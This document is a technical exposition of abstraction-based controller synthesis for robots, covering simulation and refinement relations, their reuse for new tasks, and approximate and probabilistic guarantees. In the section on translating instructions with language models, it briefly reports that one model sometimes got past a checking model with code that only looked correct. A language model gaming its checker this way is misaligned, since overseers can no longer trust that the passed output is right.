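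To see why, take any run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the robot under this controller. At each step k, the quantizer returns a partner yₖ of xₖ, and C picks an input that is available in yₖ. The availability condition ensures that the robot can apply this input. The successor condition ensures that every partner of xₖ₊₁, including yₖ₊₁, is a successor of yₖ under the same input. So y₀, y₁, y₂, … is a run of the abstraction under C and belongs to Σ₂, which implies that the robot's run belongs to Σ₁.

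The proof uses the specification only in its last step, so the theorem also covers specifications that LTL cannot express, such as "the output is 1 at every even time step". Runs that end because no move remains also count as behaviours, so a robot cannot satisfy a liveness requirement vacuously by getting stuck.

The necessity theorem is the converse. If every abstract controller that fits S₂ also works on the robot through the quantizer alone, and produces only sequences of abstract states and inputs that it could produce on S₂, then R must be a feedback refinement relation. If the successor condition fails, then under some input available in y, the robot can move from a partner x of y to a state x′ that has a partner y′ with no arrow from y. A controller that permits every available input can produce the sequence y, y′ on the robot but not on the abstraction, so a proof about the abstraction's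 runs would not cover it.

The theorem covers *every* abstract controller. For a single task, a weaker relation can sometimes suffice. Missing arrows for input −1 do no harm if the controller never applies −1, but the next controller might apply it.

The order of the quantifiers matters for unseen tasks because R comes first, and the same quantizer then works for any specification and any abstract controller that satisfies it. Calbert mentions a more general relation, also from 2024, that exists exactly when some, but perhaps not all, abstract controllers carry over. This relation may be enough for one task, but it doesn't let an engineer exchange the controller freely.

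Calbert and colleagues extended the two-way result to alternating simulation, memoryless concretization and two other relations. They treat the robot and its interface as one system that takes abstract inputs. The interface is correct exactly when there is a feedback refinement relation from this combined system to the abstraction, so the theorems of Reissig and colleagues apply to the combined system.

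An interface here has a memory, a function that picks the concrete input, and a function that updates the memory. The order of the quantifiers determines what each function may read, since a choice can depend only on what comes before it in the formula. A relation of a given type exists if and only if an interface with the corresponding structure works for every abstract controller.

The two further relations fix the next abstract state earlier. *Predictive simulation* fixes it before the environment acts. *Feedforward abstraction* fixes it without using the concrete state, so the controller can plan the whole sequence of cells in advance. For both, the converse requires an extra technical assumption about the interface. In the table, y is the current abstract state, which the interface either stores or determines from the robot's position.

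| Relation | Requirement for each pair (x, y) and abstract input v | Picks u from | Finds the next abstract state from | Looks up the abstraction at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | Some u such that every outcome has a partner in Δ₂(y, v) | x, y, v | y, v, x′ | Yes |
| Predictive simulation | Some u and one y′ in Δ₂(y, v) that is a partner of every outcome | x, y, v | x, y, v, u | Yes |
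| Feedforward abstraction | As above, with the same y′ for all partners x of y | x, y, v, y′ | y, v | Yes |
| Memoryless concretization | Some u such that all partners of every outcome are in Δ₂(y, v) | x, y, v | x′ | No |
| Feedback refinement | The same, with u = v | v | x′ | No |

Calbert and colleagues compare these structures on a one-dimensional system with five cells, two of which overlap. The alternating simulation, predictive and feedforward relations all guarantee that the system reaches its target within three steps. With the predictive relation, the system can finish in two steps if it is in a favourable part of a cell. The memoryless relation guarantees arrival only within four steps, but its controller no longer needs the abstraction once the design is complete.

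None of these theorems guarantees that a winning controller exists for the abstract game. An abstraction with a single state and a transition back to itself satisfies all the definitions for the corridor robot, but it is useless for any task that depends on where the robot is.

### A parking bay in the corridor

The choice of relation can determine whether a task is solvable. Suppose the corridor robot can choose any u between −1 and 1, and the corridor is divided into twenty cells of width η = 0.5 metres. A parking bay fills cell 10, from 5 to 5.5 metres, and the robot must drive into it and stay there forever.

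With a feedback refinement relation, the robot applies the same u everywhere in cell 10. At the left end, u must be at least 0.2, or an error of −0.2 would push the robot out. Close to the right end, u must be at most −0.2. No input satisfies both conditions, so the abstract game has no winning controller. With this relation, the smallest stretch in which a controller can keep the robot is two cells, or 1 metre, using u = 0.25 in the left cell and u = −0.25 in the right one.

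No controller that reads only the cell number can guarantee that the robot stays in the bay, so the limitation does not come from the proof method. While the robot is in cell 10, its sensor returns the same number at every step, and the range of positions it might occupy grows by 0.4 metres per step. After two steps the range is at least 0.8 metres wide, which is wider than the bay.

An interface that reads x and steers to the centre of a cell removes the nondeterminism. The abstract inputs become "left", "stay" and "right", and the interface applies u = c − x, where c is the centre of the chosen cell. For "stay", u lies between −0.25 and 0.25. For a move to a neighbouring cell, its size is at most 0.75, so the motor can always deliver it. The next position is c + w, which is within 0.2 metres of the centre. The cell extends 0.25 metres to each side, so the next position is always inside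 it, and every abstract input has exactly one arrow.

Solving the game now only requires finding a path. From cell 0 the robot moves right ten times and then stays, and from then on it is always between 5.05 and 5.45 metres. With the interface, the certified stretch is 0.5 metres, half of what feedback refinement needed with the same cells. No controller can guarantee a stretch shorter than 0.4 metres, because the error alone spreads the next position over that length. A bay of 0.4 metres still can't be certified with this abstraction, because no whole cell fits inside it.

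This relation is an alternating simulation and, because the cells don't overlap, also a memoryless concretization relation. It is also a feedforward abstraction relation because the abstraction is deterministic. It cannot be a feedback refinement relation between the robot and the abstraction, because the interface translates "right" as 0.75 at the left end of a cell and as little more than 0.25 at the right end. However, the robot together with its interface has a feedback refinement relation to the abstraction, so any other task on these twenty cells can use the same interface.

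The interface slows the robot to about half a metre per step, although the motor could manage a full metre. Engineers can recover the speed on open stretches by adding a fourth abstract input, "full speed ahead", with u = 1 and arrows to three cells, and letting the abstract controller choose when to use it. The interface also relies on an accurate position measurement, and this requirement is harder to avoid. The robot has only 5 centimetres to spare on each side of the cell, so a larger error in the measured x can carry it out of the bay.

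## Changing the goal or the obstacles while the dynamics stay fixed

Suppose engineers have proved a relation between the corridor robot and an abstraction, and somebody then moves a crate or asks for a different destination. The argument that the guarantee extends to the new task has three premises:

1. The relation still holds, because the robot moves as it did before.
2. The engineers can label the cells cautiously for the new task: unsafe if any part touches an obstacle, goal only if the goal covers the whole cell.
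3. They run the synthesis algorithm again on the relabelled abstraction, and it finds a controller that wins from the robot's current cell.

The robot therefore performs the new task safely under the new controller, as long as the floor's errors stay within the assumed bound. This inference is valid because it only applies the sufficiency theorem of Reissig and colleagues to a new specification. But each premise can fail in practice, and the conclusion does not extend to the old controller.

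### Keeping the abstraction, replacing the controller

Suppose the cells are one metre long, the inputs are −1, 0 and +1, and crates fill the corridor from 3 metres to the right end. Only cells 0, 1 and 2 are free. The safety algorithm leaves one input in each, +1 in cell 0, 0 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 2. From any of these cells the next position lies between 0.8 and 2.2 metres, so the robot never touches the wall or the crates, and the 3-metre stretch is certified.

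Now somebody pushes the crates up to the 2-metre mark. The robot moves as before, so the relation and all the arrows stay the same, but the old controller is no longer safe. At 1.9 metres the robot is in cell 1 and applies 0, and the floor's error may carry it to 2.1 metres, into the crates. The abstraction already had an arrow from cell 1 to cell 2, and only the label of cell 2 has changed. An engineer who checks the old controller against the new labels will find the problem before the robot moves.

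Rerunning the synthesis does not help here. With only cells 0 and 1 free, each of the three inputs has an arrow from both cells that leads out of the free stretch, so the algorithm removes all six pairs in the first round and finds no controller. A controller that applies +1 below 0.5 metres, −1 from 1.5 metres upwards, and 0 in between would nevertheless work, keeping the robot between 0.3 and 1.7 metres after the first step. The one-metre cells are too coarse to express this rule, but half-metre cells would be enough.

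The abstraction, the interface and the synthesis method transfer, but the controller generally does not. The controller does transfer when every behaviour that satisfies the old specification also satisfies the new one, for example when the only change is the removal of obstacles.

| Change | Abstraction | Labels | Old controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting position | Keep | Keep | Keep if it wins from the new cell |
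| Obstacle removed | Keep | Update | Keep |
| Obstacle added | Keep | Update | Check against the new labels |
| Goal moved | Keep | Update | Replace |
| New formula about the same regions | Keep | Keep | Replace, unless the old formula implies the new one |

### Walls built into the abstraction

An abstraction can contain parts of the old task, so the first premise may not hold even when only the task changes. In an example from Reissig and colleagues, a vehicle patrols forever between two corners of a maze. Their software took 2.25 seconds to compute an abstraction with about 37 million transitions and another 0.54 seconds to solve the game. If only the two corners changed, the software would have to repeat only the second computation.

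However, Reissig and colleagues left out all transitions from cells that touch a wall, since no successful run visits those cells. This saves work, but it puts the walls into the abstraction as well as into the labels. Adding a wall is still easy, because the new labels forbid its cells. Removing a wall also preserves the relation, but the cells where it stood have no available inputs. Every controller has to avoid the new opening until an engineer computes the missing transitions.

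*Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) goes further in this direction by computing transitions during synthesis, and only for regions that synthesis has to explore at a particular cell width. The algorithm starts with the coarsest cells and uses finer ones where those fail. This is efficient for a single safety task, but the abstraction is tailored to that task, and the next one may involve regions with no computed transitions. Engineers who expect many tasks therefore have a reason to compute the full abstraction once.

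### Cautious labels

Cautious labelling keeps the argument sound but reduces the usable floor area. In the maze, each target is a square with sides of 0.5, while the cells are 0.2 wide and do not line up with its edges. Only a two-by-two block of cells fits inside, so the controller can rely on only 64% of each target's area.

The labels can also remove a certificate when there is no danger. Suppose the crates in the corridor stop at 2.5 metres instead of 2. They touch cell 2, so the whole cell is labelled unsafe, and the algorithm fails just as it did before. But the old controller for the 3-metre stretch never takes the robot beyond 2.2 metres, so it would still be safe, although the engineer no longer has a proof of this.

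Being cautious means enlarging obstacles and shrinking goals, but some tasks use the same region in both roles, such as "visit the loading bay, but stay out of it while a truck is there". DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, handle this by first rewriting the formula so that "not" appears only directly before labels. They then enlarge each region that follows a "not" and shrink every other region. The margin is the greatest distance the robot can cover between two samples, so it also accounts for motion between them.

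Whether the truck is there doesn't depend on the robot's position, so it can't be a fixed label on the cells. DeCastro and colleagues therefore give the imagined opponent another move, in which it sets the sensor readings. The specification has to state what the opponent may do, for example by assuming that the truck always leaves eventually. The guarantee then depends on this assumption about the surroundings as well as on the model of the robot.

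The labels can only be as accurate as the map. If the map omits an obstacle, the algorithm may plan a route through that obstacle, even though every step of the proof is correct for the map.

### When the algorithm finds no controller

Failures of the third premise are visible, so it is the least dangerous of the three, but a failure can have several causes. Bayat and Jungers tried to synthesize controllers for 1,126 different formulas for a vehicle in one environment. They succeeded for 88.1%, the game had no winning controller for 3.4%, and the computation exceeded its budget for the other 8.5%. Each formula in the 3.4% may be impossible for the vehicle itself or only for the abstraction.

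Small differences in the abstraction can determine whether a controller is found. Reissig and colleagues repeated the maze computation with a cruder bound on how far apart neighbouring trajectories can drift. The bound was still correct and added only 16% more transitions, but the game no longer had a winning controller.

The controller also has to win from the robot's current state. Bayat and colleagues' 2026 system, which combines translation from English with synthesis, lets the user interrupt the vehicle and give it a new requirement. The proof for the first task does not show that the second can be won from the cell where the interruption happens. They report that synthesis succeeded for 97.27% of the correctly translated requirements that their software supports, but they count synthesis as successful if the controller wins from at least one state, which may not be the vehicle's current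 state. All the controllers they obtained satisfied their specifications, as the theory predicts.

DeCastro and colleagues show how a reasonable task can become impossible on a particular robot. In their example, a factory robot must keep visiting a stockroom and two workstations but stay out of any workstation that is occupied. The task is solvable on a plain map of adjacent rooms, where the robot can stop at once. But a robot with inertia might need two cells to stop, and if someone enters the workstation when the robot is closer than that, it has no permitted move left. People could also step in and out of the workstation each time the robot approaches, so that it keeps turning round and never arrives.

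After such a failure, their software proposes additional assumptions. For a robot that has to avoid a door when it is closed, it could propose that the door never closes while the robot is within a metre of it. This assumption makes the task easier, so synthesis can succeed, but the robot is safe only if the door behaves this way. DeCastro and colleagues acknowledge that automatic revisions may no longer match what the user intended, so the software explains each one in a plain sentence, and the user decides whether to accept it.

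### Guarantees that do not add up

New floor plans often combine familiar obstacles, but certifying each obstacle once and combining the certificates on site doesn't work, even when every certificate is correct.

Suppose wall A closes off everything to the left of 4 metres in the corridor, and wall B closes off everything to the right of 5.2 metres. With only wall A, a robot to its right has cells 4 to 9, and the algorithm certifies that it can avoid the wall forever. With only wall B, which touches cell 5, the robot has cells 0 to 4, and the algorithm certifies that it can avoid that wall forever too. Both certificates cover a robot at 4.6 metres.

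With both walls in place, no controller can keep the robot safe. At 4.1 metres, every input can lead to a collision, since 0 may take the robot to 3.9 metres, +1 may take it to 5.3, and −1 takes it straight into wall A. The robot cannot prevent errors from bringing it to 4.1 metres. At 4.6 metres it has to apply 0, because either of the other inputs would drive it into a wall at once, and errors of −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1 can then bring it to 4.1. A finer abstraction would not help, because the three inputs are too coarse for a gap of 1.2 metres. The motor from the parking-bay example could easily keep the robot safe, because its inputs are freely adjustable.

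Let W(A) be the set of positions from which some controller can avoid wall A forever, and define W(B) and W(A and B) in the same way. Then

W(A and B) ⊆ W(A) ∩ W(B),

and the two sides can differ as much as possible. Here the left side is empty, while the right side is the whole stretch between the walls. The two certificates rely on different controllers. In cell 4, the only input that is safe with respect to wall A is +1, and the only one that is safe with respect to wall B is −1.

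Proofs about a single controller can be combined. If all its runs avoid wall A and all avoid wall B, then all avoid both walls. A designer can therefore verify a controller against each requirement separately, but has to synthesize it for all of them together. Similarly, a proof for each skill in a certified library does not show that the robot can satisfy all the skills' requirements at the same time.

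### One abstraction for a robot arm

*A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (Long, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the central argument to the arm of a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1 U1. The manufacturer's software can move the arm to given joint angles and open or close the fingers. Each movement is reliable by itself, but the software doesn't ensure that a sequence of movements keeps the whole arm clear of obstacles. Long and colleagues added a planner that chooses the sequence and checks it before the arm moves.

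Their model is θ′ = θ + u, where θ is the list of joint angles and u is the change that the planner commands. The cells form a uniform grid over the joint angles. The model has no disturbance, and each input moves every point in a cell by the same amount, so the whole cell lands on exactly one other cell. In the corridor, if the floor added no error, +1 would likewise take every position in cell 3 to cell 4. Since each cell has only one arrow per input, the game has no opponent, and synthesis becomes a search for a path.

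Long and colleagues measured an error of up to 1 centimetre at the real arm's hand and compensated for it by making every obstacle 1 centimetre thicker on all sides. A fixed margin can be enough because each command specifies a target posture, so the manufacturer's controller corrects errors instead of letting them accumulate. The controller has the same function as the interface that steered the corridor robot to the centre of its cell.

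An arm is harder to handle than the corridor because its cells are sets of joint angles while obstacles occupy ordinary space, and a single branch can block thousands of postures. Long and colleagues therefore divide the space around the robot into 1-centimetre cubes and compute in advance which postures would put some part of the arm in each cube. They built the grid and this table once, which took 50 minutes.

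For each new scene, a depth camera records which cubes are occupied, and the software uses the table to find which postures to mark as unsafe. This takes about 10 milliseconds, and the path search takes about 100 more. If the manufacturer's software generates a movement, the planner checks it against the new labels and rejects it if it passes through an unsafe cell.

Using the same abstraction, the robot grasped an object on a cluttered table, pressed a lift button and picked a berry among branches. It completed all three missions without a collision, but it attempted each only once, and Long and colleagues did not compare their planner with another one. Three successes in three independent attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The runs show that the method works on real hardware at this speed, but almost all the support for its safety comes from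 the proof.

That proof holds only if the camera detects every obstacle, the branches don't move after it records them, and the error stays within 1 centimetre. Long and colleagues measured the error at the hand, so joint errors that cancel out there could still displace the elbow. All three missions also end once the fingers finish their task, so the arm never has to carry anything away. An arm carrying an object takes up more space than the table allows for, so a carrying task would need a different table.

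Long and colleagues credit the idea of reusing one abstraction to earlier work on feedback refinement relations. They add a construction in which each input has only one outcome. It requires linear dynamics, and their robot experiment covers only the simplest case, in which the joint angles change by exactly the commanded amount. They sketch an extension to nonlinear systems but do not test it. The phrase "without retraining" in their title applies to a planner that has no learned parts. The network that proposes how to grasp an object is learned, and the proof does not cover it.

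### The right controller for the wrong task

In all these cases, somebody had already written the task correctly in logic. Many users can't do this, so several groups use a language model to translate users' instructions into logic. A simulation relation still protects against errors in control, but not against errors in the specification. If the formula doesn't express what the user meant, the robot will carry out the wrong task even though the proof is valid.

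In their 2025 work on reach-avoid tasks, Bayat and colleagues used one language model to translate a description of the environment into code for the synthesis software and a second to check the code against the description. They tested 60 instructions, with three wordings for each of 20 environments. When a language model planned the route directly, 7 results were correct. Translation and synthesis produced 34 correct results, and adding the checker raised that to 39.

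The checker also blocked most of the remaining errors. In one case, it caught an incorrect description of the obstacles by the first model. When Bayat and colleagues ran the synthesis anyway to show the result, the route avoided the obstacles in the code but not the real ones. They limited the two models to two rounds of exchange because in longer exchanges the first model sometimes got past the checker with code that only looked correct. They offer no formal guarantee for the translation.

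In Bayat and colleagues' 2026 system, the user does the checking instead, by reading an English sentence generated from the formula by fixed grammatical rules. Because no language model writes this sentence, it describes the formula that the software will use. The check matters because the best of the five models they tested translated only 48.37% of the vehicle requirements correctly, and accuracy on a broader set of formulas fell as the formulas became more complex. They leave measuring the effect of the user's confirmation to future work.

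NL2RCtrl, Bayat and Jungers's system, has a language model translate a request into a formula ten times, groups the equivalent translations and ranks the groups by size. It joins the k largest groups with "and" and synthesizes a controller for the combined formula. For example, "reach the goal without touching the plate" could mean that the robot must avoid the plate until it reaches the goal, or that it must avoid the plate forever. A controller that satisfies both readings is right whichever one the user meant. But a larger k makes the formula stricter, and synthesis may then fail, in which case NL2RCtrl abstains instead of issuing a controller.

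The value of k comes from n earlier requests whose intended formulas are known. For each of these, the loss is 1 if the software would issue a controller although the combined formula does not imply the intended one, and 0 otherwise. The software uses the smallest k for which

(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the accepted risk. If no k qualifies, it abstains on every request.

Bayat and Jungers calibrated the method on 300 formulas and tested it on 826 others. With α = 0.15, the software issued a controller for 84.55% of the requests, and the measured risk was 13.49%. With a single translation and no calibration, it issued a controller for 88.54%, and the risk was 22.68%. With α = 0.10, the software abstained every time. Combining more translations cannot help when all ten share the same mistake, and even the formula that combined all ten was satisfiable and implied the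 intended one for only 82% of the requests.

The bound α counts abstentions as harmless, so it does not limit the share of bad controllers among those issued. At α = 0.15, roughly one in six issued controllers was built from a formula that did not imply what the user meant, although not all of these controllers would break the requirement. The bound assumes exchangeable requests and a fixed system. It therefore covers unseen requests for the same map, but a new floor plan changes which formulas have a controller, so the calibration may no longer be valid.

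This is a much weaker assurance than synthesis gives for the control part, so it makes sense to keep the most important requirement out of the translation. Bayat and Jungers' software adds □ ¬obstacle to every formula, and the language model translates only the part about where to go. A mistranslation can then send the vehicle to the wrong region, but not into an obstacle that is on the map. In the 2025 system, the language model also wrote the coordinates of the obstacles, so one wrong number could put a wall in the wrong place.

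## Relations that hold only approximately or with some probability

Many machines have no exact abstraction small enough to be useful, so engineers often accept a tolerance in distance, a small chance of failure, or both. A controller for a new task still carries over to the machine, but with a weaker guarantee, and some guarantees weaken further with every step the machine takes.

### A margin around every obstacle

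Antoine Girard and George Pappas introduced approximate simulation in 2007. It assumes that every state has an output, such as the robot's position, and that we can measure the distance between two outputs. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (Pola, Girard and Tabuada, 2007), a relation R is an *ε-approximate simulation relation* if it matches moves as an ordinary simulation does, but related states need only have outputs at most ε apart, not the same labels. If the matching works in both directions, R is an ε-approximate bisimulation. For control, as in Paulo Tabuada's 2009 textbook, R must match inputs and outcomes as an alternating simulation does.

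Since partners always move to partners, their outputs stay within ε of each other throughout a run of any length. If the abstract run stays more than ε away from every obstacle, the robot can't touch one. If the abstract run reaches a point at least ε inside the goal, the robot is in the goal too. So for each new task, an engineer enlarges the obstacles by ε, shrinks the goals by ε, and solves the game on the abstraction as before.

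With ε = 0.5 metres, a crate from 5 to 5.5 metres in the corridor blocks everything from 4.5 to 6. The goal at the right end loses half a metre at its edge and another half at the wall, so it shrinks from two metres to one. Two crates less than a metre apart leave no usable floor between them. The relation doesn't change, and the engineer knows ε before seeing the task.

### Errors that fade and errors that build up

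How small ε can be depends on whether small errors shrink as the system runs. A system is *incrementally stable* if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other, wherever they start. Formally, there is a function β such that two such runs starting a distance d apart are at most β(d, t) apart after time t, and β(d, t) falls to zero as t grows.

Pola and colleagues use grid points a distance η apart as abstract states. From each grid point, they compute where the concrete system would be after one sampling period τ and round the result to the nearest grid point. The abstract inputs also lie on a grid, with spacing μ. The two systems are ε-bisimilar if

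β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε,

where γ(μ) bounds the effect of rounding the input. Two partners that start ε apart are at most β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) apart after one period, and rounding the state adds at most η/2. If the total is no more than ε, they are still partners, and the argument repeats.

Suppose a system follows x′ = 0.5x + u and the abstraction rounds by up to η/2 at each step. If two related states are a distance e apart, their next distance is at most 0.5e + η/2. Starting from zero, the bound rises through η/2, 3η/4 and 7η/8 and converges to η, so ε = η works. For x′ = 0.9x + u, only a tenth of the old error disappears at each step, so the bound converges to 5η, and keeping the same ε requires a grid five times finer in each dimension. For x′ = x + u, the bound grows by η/2 at each step, so no finite ε works.

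Apart from the floor's error, the last equation is the same as the corridor robot's. Suppose η = 0.5 and the controller keeps applying an input of 0.2. At each step, the abstraction moves 0.2 metres from its grid point and rounds back to the same point, while the robot keeps moving, so after ten steps they are two metres apart. Feedback refinement relations avoid this drift because the controller gets the robot's actual cell from the quantizer at each step.

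An interface can also prevent the drift. If v is the abstract input and y the abstract position, the interface can apply u = v + (y − x)/2, which halves the old error at each step and gives ε = η, as in the first example. The interface for the parking bay removed all of the old error, so only the floor's 0.2 metres remained. Pola and colleagues point out that such a correction may require more than the motor can deliver.

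Some systems have no useful approximation of this kind. Pola and colleagues consider the equation ẋ = x with no input, whose runs move apart exponentially. An abstraction with countably many states has to pair two different starting positions with the same abstract state. The runs from those positions are eventually more than 2ε apart, so no single abstract run can stay within ε of both.

Their positive example is a damped pendulum with a motor. With a sampling period of two seconds and grid points 0.4 apart, 25 abstract states are enough for ε = 0.25. The three terms in the condition are about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2, so most of the error comes from rounding the state. The inputs need a much finer grid, with about 20,000 torque values. With their β, the condition cannot hold for any grid if the sampling period is shorter than about 0.87 seconds. A longer period gives errors more time to fade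 but leaves more motion between samples unchecked.

When synthesis fails, a bisimulation can also show that the task is impossible. Pola and colleagues state that a controller exists for the original system if and only if one exists for the abstraction. With a tolerance, this is true only up to ε. If the abstract game has no winning controller even with obstacles shrunk and goals enlarged by ε, the machine cannot perform the task. If a controller exists under these relaxed labels but not under the cautious ones, the machine may or may not be able to perform the task.

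Their pendulum has no disturbance. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) extends the result to incrementally stable systems with disturbances, using an alternating version of the relation. For nonlinear systems, it proves only that a suitable abstraction exists and leaves its construction to later work.

### Commands that change too fast

An abstraction may also leave out some of the machine's variables. In *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a vehicle whose motor controls its acceleration and an abstraction whose input is speed. If the abstract controller suddenly switches to full speed, the vehicle falls behind while it accelerates. An ordinary approximate alternating simulation relation must allow every abstract input, including sudden changes, so ε must be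 large.

A *general approximate alternating simulation relation* consists of triples (x, y, v), where v is the current abstract input. A vehicle in the right place but at the wrong speed for v therefore doesn't count as a match. Every ordinary relation yields a general one with the same ε, but the converse is false. In one example, a general relation with ε = 0.5 exists but an ordinary one does not.

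In return, the abstract speed may change by at most 0.0486 per unit of time, apart from jumps small enough to fit within the tolerance. Without jumps, going from standstill to a speed of 1 takes more than 20 units of time. The limit matters for unseen tasks because the relation no longer covers every abstract controller. The limit doesn't depend on the goal or the obstacles, so an engineer can build it into the abstract game once, for instance by making the current speed part of the abstract state. The game then has more states, and tasks that need quick reactions may have no solution. Huang and colleagues construct these relations only for linear systems.

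### Matching distributions

A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres may describe the floor error more realistically than the convenient assumption that it never exceeds 0.2 metres. Errors of any size are then possible, although large ones are rare, and an input leads to a probability distribution over next positions instead of a set.

To compare such systems, Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, extend R from states to distributions. Under this extension, called a *lifting*, two distributions P₁ and P₂ are partners if there is a way to draw random pairs (x′, y′) such that x′ has distribution P₁, y′ has distribution P₂, and the pair is always in R.

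*Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) gives an example that relates each number x to its absolute value. Let P₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, and P₂ uniform between 0 and 1. The two distributions differ, but they are related because if we draw x from P₁ and set y = |x|, then y has distribution P₂.

A *probabilistic simulation relation* requires that partners have the same outputs and that, for every abstract input, some concrete input makes the two distributions of next states partners. Haesaert and colleagues prove that every abstract controller then has a concrete counterpart under which every event has exactly the same probability as in the abstraction. If the abstraction avoids the walls for 100 steps with probability 0.99, the robot also avoids them for 100 steps with probability 0.99.

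Their *(ε, δ) relations* relax both requirements. Partners' outputs may differ by up to ε, and the random pair needs to be in R only with probability at least 1 − δ. ε and δ can also account for errors from a neural planner or from a relation estimated from samples.

The corridor model with bounded errors is an approximation of this kind. If the true errors are normally distributed, an error exceeds 0.2 metres with probability 0.046 at each step, so the bounded model matches the real floor with ε = 0 and δ = 0.046. Raising the bound to 0.33 metres reduces δ to 0.001, but then no controller can give a guarantee for a stretch shorter than 0.66 metres, so the half-metre parking bay can no longer be certified.

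### A small chance at every step

Let A be a set of acceptable runs of N steps, and let A₋ε contain the runs that stay acceptable even if every output shifts by up to ε. Haesaert and colleagues prove that the concrete controller can achieve

P₁(A) ≥ P₂(A₋ε) − γ, with γ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities under the concrete and the abstract controller. The set A₋ε is the earlier margin around obstacles and goals. The number γ bounds the probability that the relation fails at least once. The exponent is N + 1 because the initial states may also fail to match.

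If the initial states do match, a failure chance of 0.001 per step gives a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095 chance of at least one failure over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the chance is 0.63, and over 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second, the relation almost certainly fails at some point. To keep the total chance below 0.001 for 10,000 steps, the chance of failure per step, δ, has to be about one in ten million. If the errors are normally distributed, this raises the bound on the floor's error only from 0.33 to about 0.53 metres. Errors with a heavier tail would need a much larger bound.

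The formula can give a worthless guarantee even when the controller works well. In one example, Haesaert and colleagues control the temperature in two rooms with an abstraction that ignores the noise and the weather. They choose ε = 0.16 degrees and δ = 0.073. The target is between 20.5 and 21 degrees in both rooms. The controller has to aim at least ε inside each limit, which leaves a range of 0.18 degrees in each room and 13% of the target's area.

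In a simulated run of 200 steps, the real and abstract temperatures were more than 0.16 degrees apart only four times, and each time the controller reset the abstraction to match the rooms again. The theory allows for about 15 such failures. But γ exceeds one half after ten steps and is practically 1 after 200, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the whole run. This is partly because γ counts every failure of the relation as a violation of the specification, although a room slightly off its predicted temperature may still be within the target.

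For some tasks, the loss stops growing once the task is complete. In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) consider specifications that a finite run can fulfil, such as reach-avoid, without setting a deadline. They compute the probability of success backwards from the goal and subtract δ at each step. They subtract nothing after the robot arrives, so the loss depends on how long it takes to get there. If it always arrives within ten steps, δ = 0.001 lowers the computed probability by at most about 0.01.

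### When the probabilities are uncertain

A lifting compares known distributions, but engineers often know a distribution only roughly. For example, they may have only enough data to estimate a range of values for a vehicle's drag. Each value gives a different distribution of next states, and nobody has assigned probabilities to the values.

Badings and Abate handle this by combining the lifting with alternating simulation. Let d₁ and d₂ stand for the unknown quantities in the concrete system and the abstraction. Their *probabilistic alternating simulation relation* requires that, for all partners x and y,

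∀v ∃u ∀d₁ ∃d₂: the distributions Δ₁(x, u, d₁) and Δ₂(y, v, d₂) are partners.

As in ordinary alternating simulation, the interface has to choose u before d₁ is known. Badings and Abate prove that, for any specification on the labels, the concrete system's worst-case probability of meeting it over d₁ is at least as high as the corresponding worst-case probability for the abstraction. Because the distributions match exactly, the guarantee does not weaken from step to step.

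They test the method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without entering unsafe regions. The vehicle has four state variables, and its abstraction has 320,000 states. With known steering and drag coefficients, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.996. When each coefficient can be anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9, the guarantee falls only to 0.995, but the number of transitions rises from 205 million to 354 million. All 10,000 simulated runs in each case succeeded, which suggests the true probability is higher than the guarantee.

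With a range from 0.7 to 1.0, however, the abstraction became too conservative to give a useful guarantee. One reason is that the imagined opponent may choose new coefficients at every step, while a real vehicle's drag would stay roughly constant. An approximate version with ε and δ is still future work, so engineers who use this relation to handle unknown coefficients have to find an exact match.

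### Safety without a deadline

Many safety requirements must hold indefinitely. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, note that the error of the finite approximations then available grew in proportion to the number of steps. A finer partition can make this error bound small for any fixed horizon, but the bound does not extend to an infinite one.

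A better approximation doesn't always help, because the true probability of staying safe forever may be zero. Whether it is zero depends on *absorbing sets*, which are sets of states the system never leaves once inside. According to a theorem in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the probability of staying in a bounded, closed safe set forever is zero from every starting point exactly when the set contains no absorbing set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) has a similar result for systems with a controller. A graph search finds the absorbing sets in a finite model, but the survey reports no method for computing them in continuous systems.

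With normally distributed errors, no part of the corridor is absorbing, so the robot will eventually hit a wall whatever its controller does, though this can take a very long time. If the robot steers back to the middle of the corridor at every step, the chance of hitting a wall at the next step is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. In the half-metre parking bay, the chance of leaving is about 0.012 per step, or 71% over 100 steps. The probability of staying safe for ever is zero in both cases, so the probability of staying safe over the robot's working life is more informative in practice.

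If errors have a strict bound and their effects shrink over time, a guarantee can hold indefinitely. Haesaert and colleagues show that if noise adds at most c to the distance between two systems at each step, and the existing distance is multiplied by a factor L below 1, the distance never exceeds c/(1 − L). For x′ = 0.5x + u with errors of up to 0.2, a margin of 0.4 around the noise-free prediction is enough at every step, with δ = 0.

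In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) also relate a noisy system to its noise-free version, but they bound the average distance between the two. The bound holds at all times if the system is incrementally stable and the noise is bounded. They can then abstract each part of a large system separately and combine the results. In tests on temperature control, this method worked for buildings of up to fourteen rooms, while abstracting the whole building at once failed beyond ten.

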